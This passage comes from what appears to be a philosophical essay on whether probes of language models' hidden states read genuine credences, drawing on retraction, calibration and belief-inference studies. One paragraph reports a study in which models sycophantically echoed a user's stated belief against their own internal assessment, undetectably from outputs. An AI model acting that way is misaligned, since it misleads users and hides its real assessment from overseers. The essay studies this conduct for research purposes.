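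To rule out such cases, Levinstein and Herrmann use three conditions that Harding proposed in 2023 for representations of linguistic properties, such as whether a word is the subject of a sentence. The pattern in the hidden states must carry information about the property, the model must use the pattern, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. Herrmann and Levinstein later called the last condition redundant for beliefs, since a model that represents claims as true or false can always misrepresent one.

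Decoding a confidence with a correctness probe, though, doesn't guarantee that the confidence can be wrong. One wrong answer doesn't show that it was, because a state that represents a 90% chance of success should accompany a wrong answer one time in ten. The state would overstate the model's chances if only 60 of 100 such answers were right. But a correctness probe fitted to those 100 answers would output 0.6, and if the state is read as 0.6, it is accurate. If the share of right answers determines what a state represents, the state can never be systematically overconfident.

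A fuel gauge would have the same problem if a mechanic repainted the dial after every check to match the amount in the tank. The gauge can be wrong only if something else fixes what the needle's position means, such as the driver's habit of refuelling when it reaches a certain mark. A model's behaviour could fix what its state means in the same way. If the prompt tells a model to answer only when it is at least 90% sure, and it answers, it is treating its state as meaning at least 90%. If it then gets only 60 out of 100 such answers right, the state misrepresents its chances.

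*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) describes internal states that appear to be wrong in this way. It studies retraction, in which a model takes back an answer it has just given. Probes for whether the model represents an answer as correct gave higher scores to answers the model didn't retract than to those it did, even when the scores didn't match whether the answers were actually correct. Steering the hidden states towards "correct" suppressed retraction, and steering them towards "incorrect" strongly promoted it.

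So when the state was wrong about an answer, the model's behaviour tended to follow the state. As with abstention, steering could have changed the tendency to retract without changing any assessment of the answer. But steering towards "incorrect" first made the model try to generate more information, such as a person's birthplace. This fits a change in assessment better, because it looks more like checking an answer than withdrawing it by reflex.

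### Do probes escape the sceptical argument?

Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute confidence to a language model usually mean it literally. They point out that researchers want models to be honest about their own confidence, and warn that a model could appear well calibrated by imitating a calibrated person. This warning makes sense only if the model's own confidence can differ from the number it gives.

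Keeling and Street are more cautious about whether such credences exist. Credences might best explain some abilities, such as navigating a simulated place described in text, but statistical patterns in language might explain them as well. Keeling and Street accept that truth probes find information about truth in hidden states, but argue that the underlying attitude need not be a belief. A probe would also work if the model had desires whose strength happened to correlate with truth. Even a belief-like representation might not come in degrees.

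The remaining claim is that the usual measurements may fail to track credences even if models have them. A stated confidence is one random draw from several that the model could have given. The share of repeated answers that agree depends on settings chosen by the user, such as the temperature. Output probabilities belong to tokens, whereas credences belong to propositions. One might ask whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club* and calculate

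credence = P(words for yes) / (P(words for yes) + P(words for no)).

But suppose the model gives 0.70 to "yes", 0.10 to "no" and 0.12 to "probably". The formula gives 0.875 and ignores "probably", which also expresses a degree of confidence. Rewording the question can also change the probabilities.

Keeling and Street set probes aside in this part of their argument, and probes avoid some of these problems. A probe applied at the end of a question doesn't depend on the temperature or on which tokens are sampled, and doesn't need a rule for combining "yes", "sure" and "probably".

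A probe's output also depends on arbitrary choices, since the researcher picks the layer, the token, the labels and the training questions. Rewording a question changes the hidden state too. Most importantly, Keeling and Street ask for a mechanism that would make the measurement track the model's credences. Fitting a probe does not meet this demand at all, because training on correctness labels provides a mechanism for tracking accuracy instead. Interventions partly meet it, because they can show that a state causes the behaviour that a credence should cause.

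### What kind of thing is a credence?

Part of the disagreement about probes is about what credences are. On the view that Keeling and Street call *mentalist*, a credence is a real internal state that helps to cause behaviour. The credence reading fits this view most naturally. The view allows a model and a person to have the same kind of state despite being made of very different materials, and it explains why interventions matter more than predictions. If one state affects a model's ratings, its willingness to answer and its retractions, calling that state a confidence explains why those behaviours vary together.

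The mentalist can also make sense of a model that acts against its own assessment. *Belief Without Justification* studied sycophancy in 11 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. When a user stated the opposite belief, the models' behaviour followed the user rather than their own representation of the world, and tests of their outputs alone couldn't detect the difference. In ten of the models, this depended mainly on one component of a single weight matrix, and weakening that component reduced sycophancy by 31 to 77 percentage points. Someone who judged only by the replies might conclude that the models' beliefs had changed.

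On the rival view, credences are whatever best explains an agent's behaviour, so there may be no single variable for a probe to find. People successfully attributed beliefs to one another long before anyone could look inside a brain, and economists derive credences from choices without asking how the brain stores them. Herrmann and Levinstein preferred to look inside models because the models' behaviour seemed too limited to reveal stable beliefs. That reason is weaker for models that make many kinds of decisions.

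*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) treats a belief as a hidden quantity that each output reflects only noisily. It infers this quantity for each case from a model's responses to several different prompts and checks how coherently the model behaves. For example, a model might rate a patient's risk of disease at 80%, accept a bet that makes sense only above 70% and order a test that is worthwhile only above 75%. A single credence of about 0.8 would explain all three responses. The paper covers screening for chronic kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf and forecasts of social science experiments, and concludes that belief is a useful concept for predicting what highly capable models do in such settings.

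Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods which match internal features to beliefs are too fragile to answer the main questions about models. Someone who holds this view could still use a probe to estimate a model's credence. The probe's output would count as an estimate if it agreed with the credence inferred from the model's behaviour, whether or not the decoded direction caused that behaviour.

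The difficulty for this view is that a model's behaviour may support more than one answer about its credence. *LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian* compared several ways for models to take account of evidence. Some gave nearly Bayesian updates, while others followed a learned heuristic that often performed better. If a model's apparent credence depends on how someone asks it to use the evidence, an interpreter has to say which behaviour counts. The sycophantic models raise a similar problem, though a defender could reply that they behave differently when no user has voiced an opinion, so a wider sample of behaviour would reveal the assessment their replies concealed.

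A third view is that a correctness probe is only a useful forecaster of accuracy. Someone can accept this whether or not they believe models have credences. The view's main attraction is that it explains the probe's success without appealing to a credence, since researchers trained the probe to forecast accuracy. Probes trained on other models' hidden states often forecast a model's accuracy about as well.

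Even if a probe's output perfectly matches a rational credence, the model may not use what the probe decodes. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gave models sequences from hidden Markov models, for which researchers can calculate an ideal observer's exact beliefs. In OLMo-2-1B, a linear probe decoded the ideal belief well, but patching failed completely even when the researchers replaced the whole hidden state. In another of the study's tests, patching failed this way only in the earliest layers. A model might recompute the belief from the preceding text, so a failed patch doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the belief. But it does show that accurate decoding, even of a Bayesian probability, isn't enough to identify the state that the model acts on.

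Suppose the state a probe reads affects several kinds of behaviour in the way a confidence should. Calling the probe only a forecaster of accuracy would still describe how researchers made it, but the pattern in behaviour would need a separate explanation.

### From "my answer is right" to "Canberra is the capital"

A correctness probe concerns the proposition that the model's answer is right, not the proposition that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Before the model answers, the two can have quite different probabilities. If the model would give answer i with probability qᵢ and has a credence cᵢ in that answer, its confidence that it will be right should be

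q₁c₁ + q₂c₂ + …

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 that Canberra is the capital of Australia and 0.4 that Sydney is, and gives each answer with probability equal to its credence. By its own credences, its chance of answering correctly is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. A probe that perfectly read the model's confidence that it will answer correctly would therefore output 0.52, which is not the model's credence in either answer.

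If a model answers "Canberra", its answer is right exactly when Canberra is the capital, but the model can be confident of one without being confident of the other. A pupil who copies an answer from the best student in the class can be confident that it is right without understanding what it says. Similarly, a model might have a state whose value is high for the kinds of questions it usually gets right, without being confident about Canberra in particular. A model could also be sure that Daniel Bernoulli worked in mathematics while correctly expecting that answer to be marked wrong under ParaRel's answer key.

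Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence criterion suggests how to close this gap. If the model is confident in the proposition that Canberra is Australia's capital, the decoded confidence should also be high when another person says so, and low for the claim that it isn't. The confidence should also affect the model's answers to other questions. Sydney is on the coast and Canberra isn't, so making the model more confident that Sydney is the capital should make it more likely to say that the capital is on the coast.

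Some results connect judgements about statements with judgements about the model's own answers. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* built on earlier researchers' directions for whether statements are factually correct. It found that these internal beliefs predict and affect whether a model retracts its own answer. Gemma could also judge answers attributed to someone else. Neither result shows that the judgement carries over to what follows from the answer, as confidence in a proposition should.

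### From a graded signal to a definite probability

A rising confidence signal can cause a model to answer more often even if the signal's values don't stand for particular probabilities. Suppose the signal takes the values 1, 2 and 3. One probe might turn these into 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, while another, trained on easier questions, turns them into 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95. Both probes preserve the order, and the model behaves the same whichever one the researcher uses. So there is no reason to treat one set of numbers rather than the other as the model's credences unless something in the model favours that set.

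Even a close match to known probabilities only partly solves this problem. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* fitted a new probe for every sequence of symbols, using 1,000 token positions to fit it and another 4,000 to test it. Because the probe changed with each sequence, the results don't show that the model has one fixed scale on which a given state always means 0.7.

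Decision theory offers a way to fix the scale. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points and abstaining scores 0. An agent with credence p in its answer expects p − k(1 − p) points from giving it, so it should answer when

p > k / (1 + k).

The threshold is 0.5 if k is 1, 0.75 if k is 3 and 0.9 if k is 9. If the model is indifferent between answering and abstaining when k is 3, its signal in that case stands for a credence of 0.75. Coherence can fix some values without a points system. If exactly one of four answers must be right and the signal is the same for all four, that signal should stand for a credence of 0.25.

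The method assumes that the model chooses whatever maximizes its expected points. A model that puts extra weight on avoiding errors might abstain at a credence of 0.85 when k is 3, which would make its credence look lower than 0.75. Choices depend on both credences and values, which is one reason researchers can't infer GPT-4o's exact confidence from its frequent abstentions. To separate the two, they would need to find a single set of values that explains several kinds of decisions, including some where the model can't abstain.

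A model's choices may never narrow its credence to a single number, but that wouldn't stop the signal from counting as its credence. Few people have a credence of exactly 0.73 in anything. If a model consistently answers when k is 1 and abstains when k is 3, and nothing suggests that it values points unusually, we could say its credence lies between 0.5 and 0.75. A probe that outputs 0.73 would then be more precise than the credence it measures.
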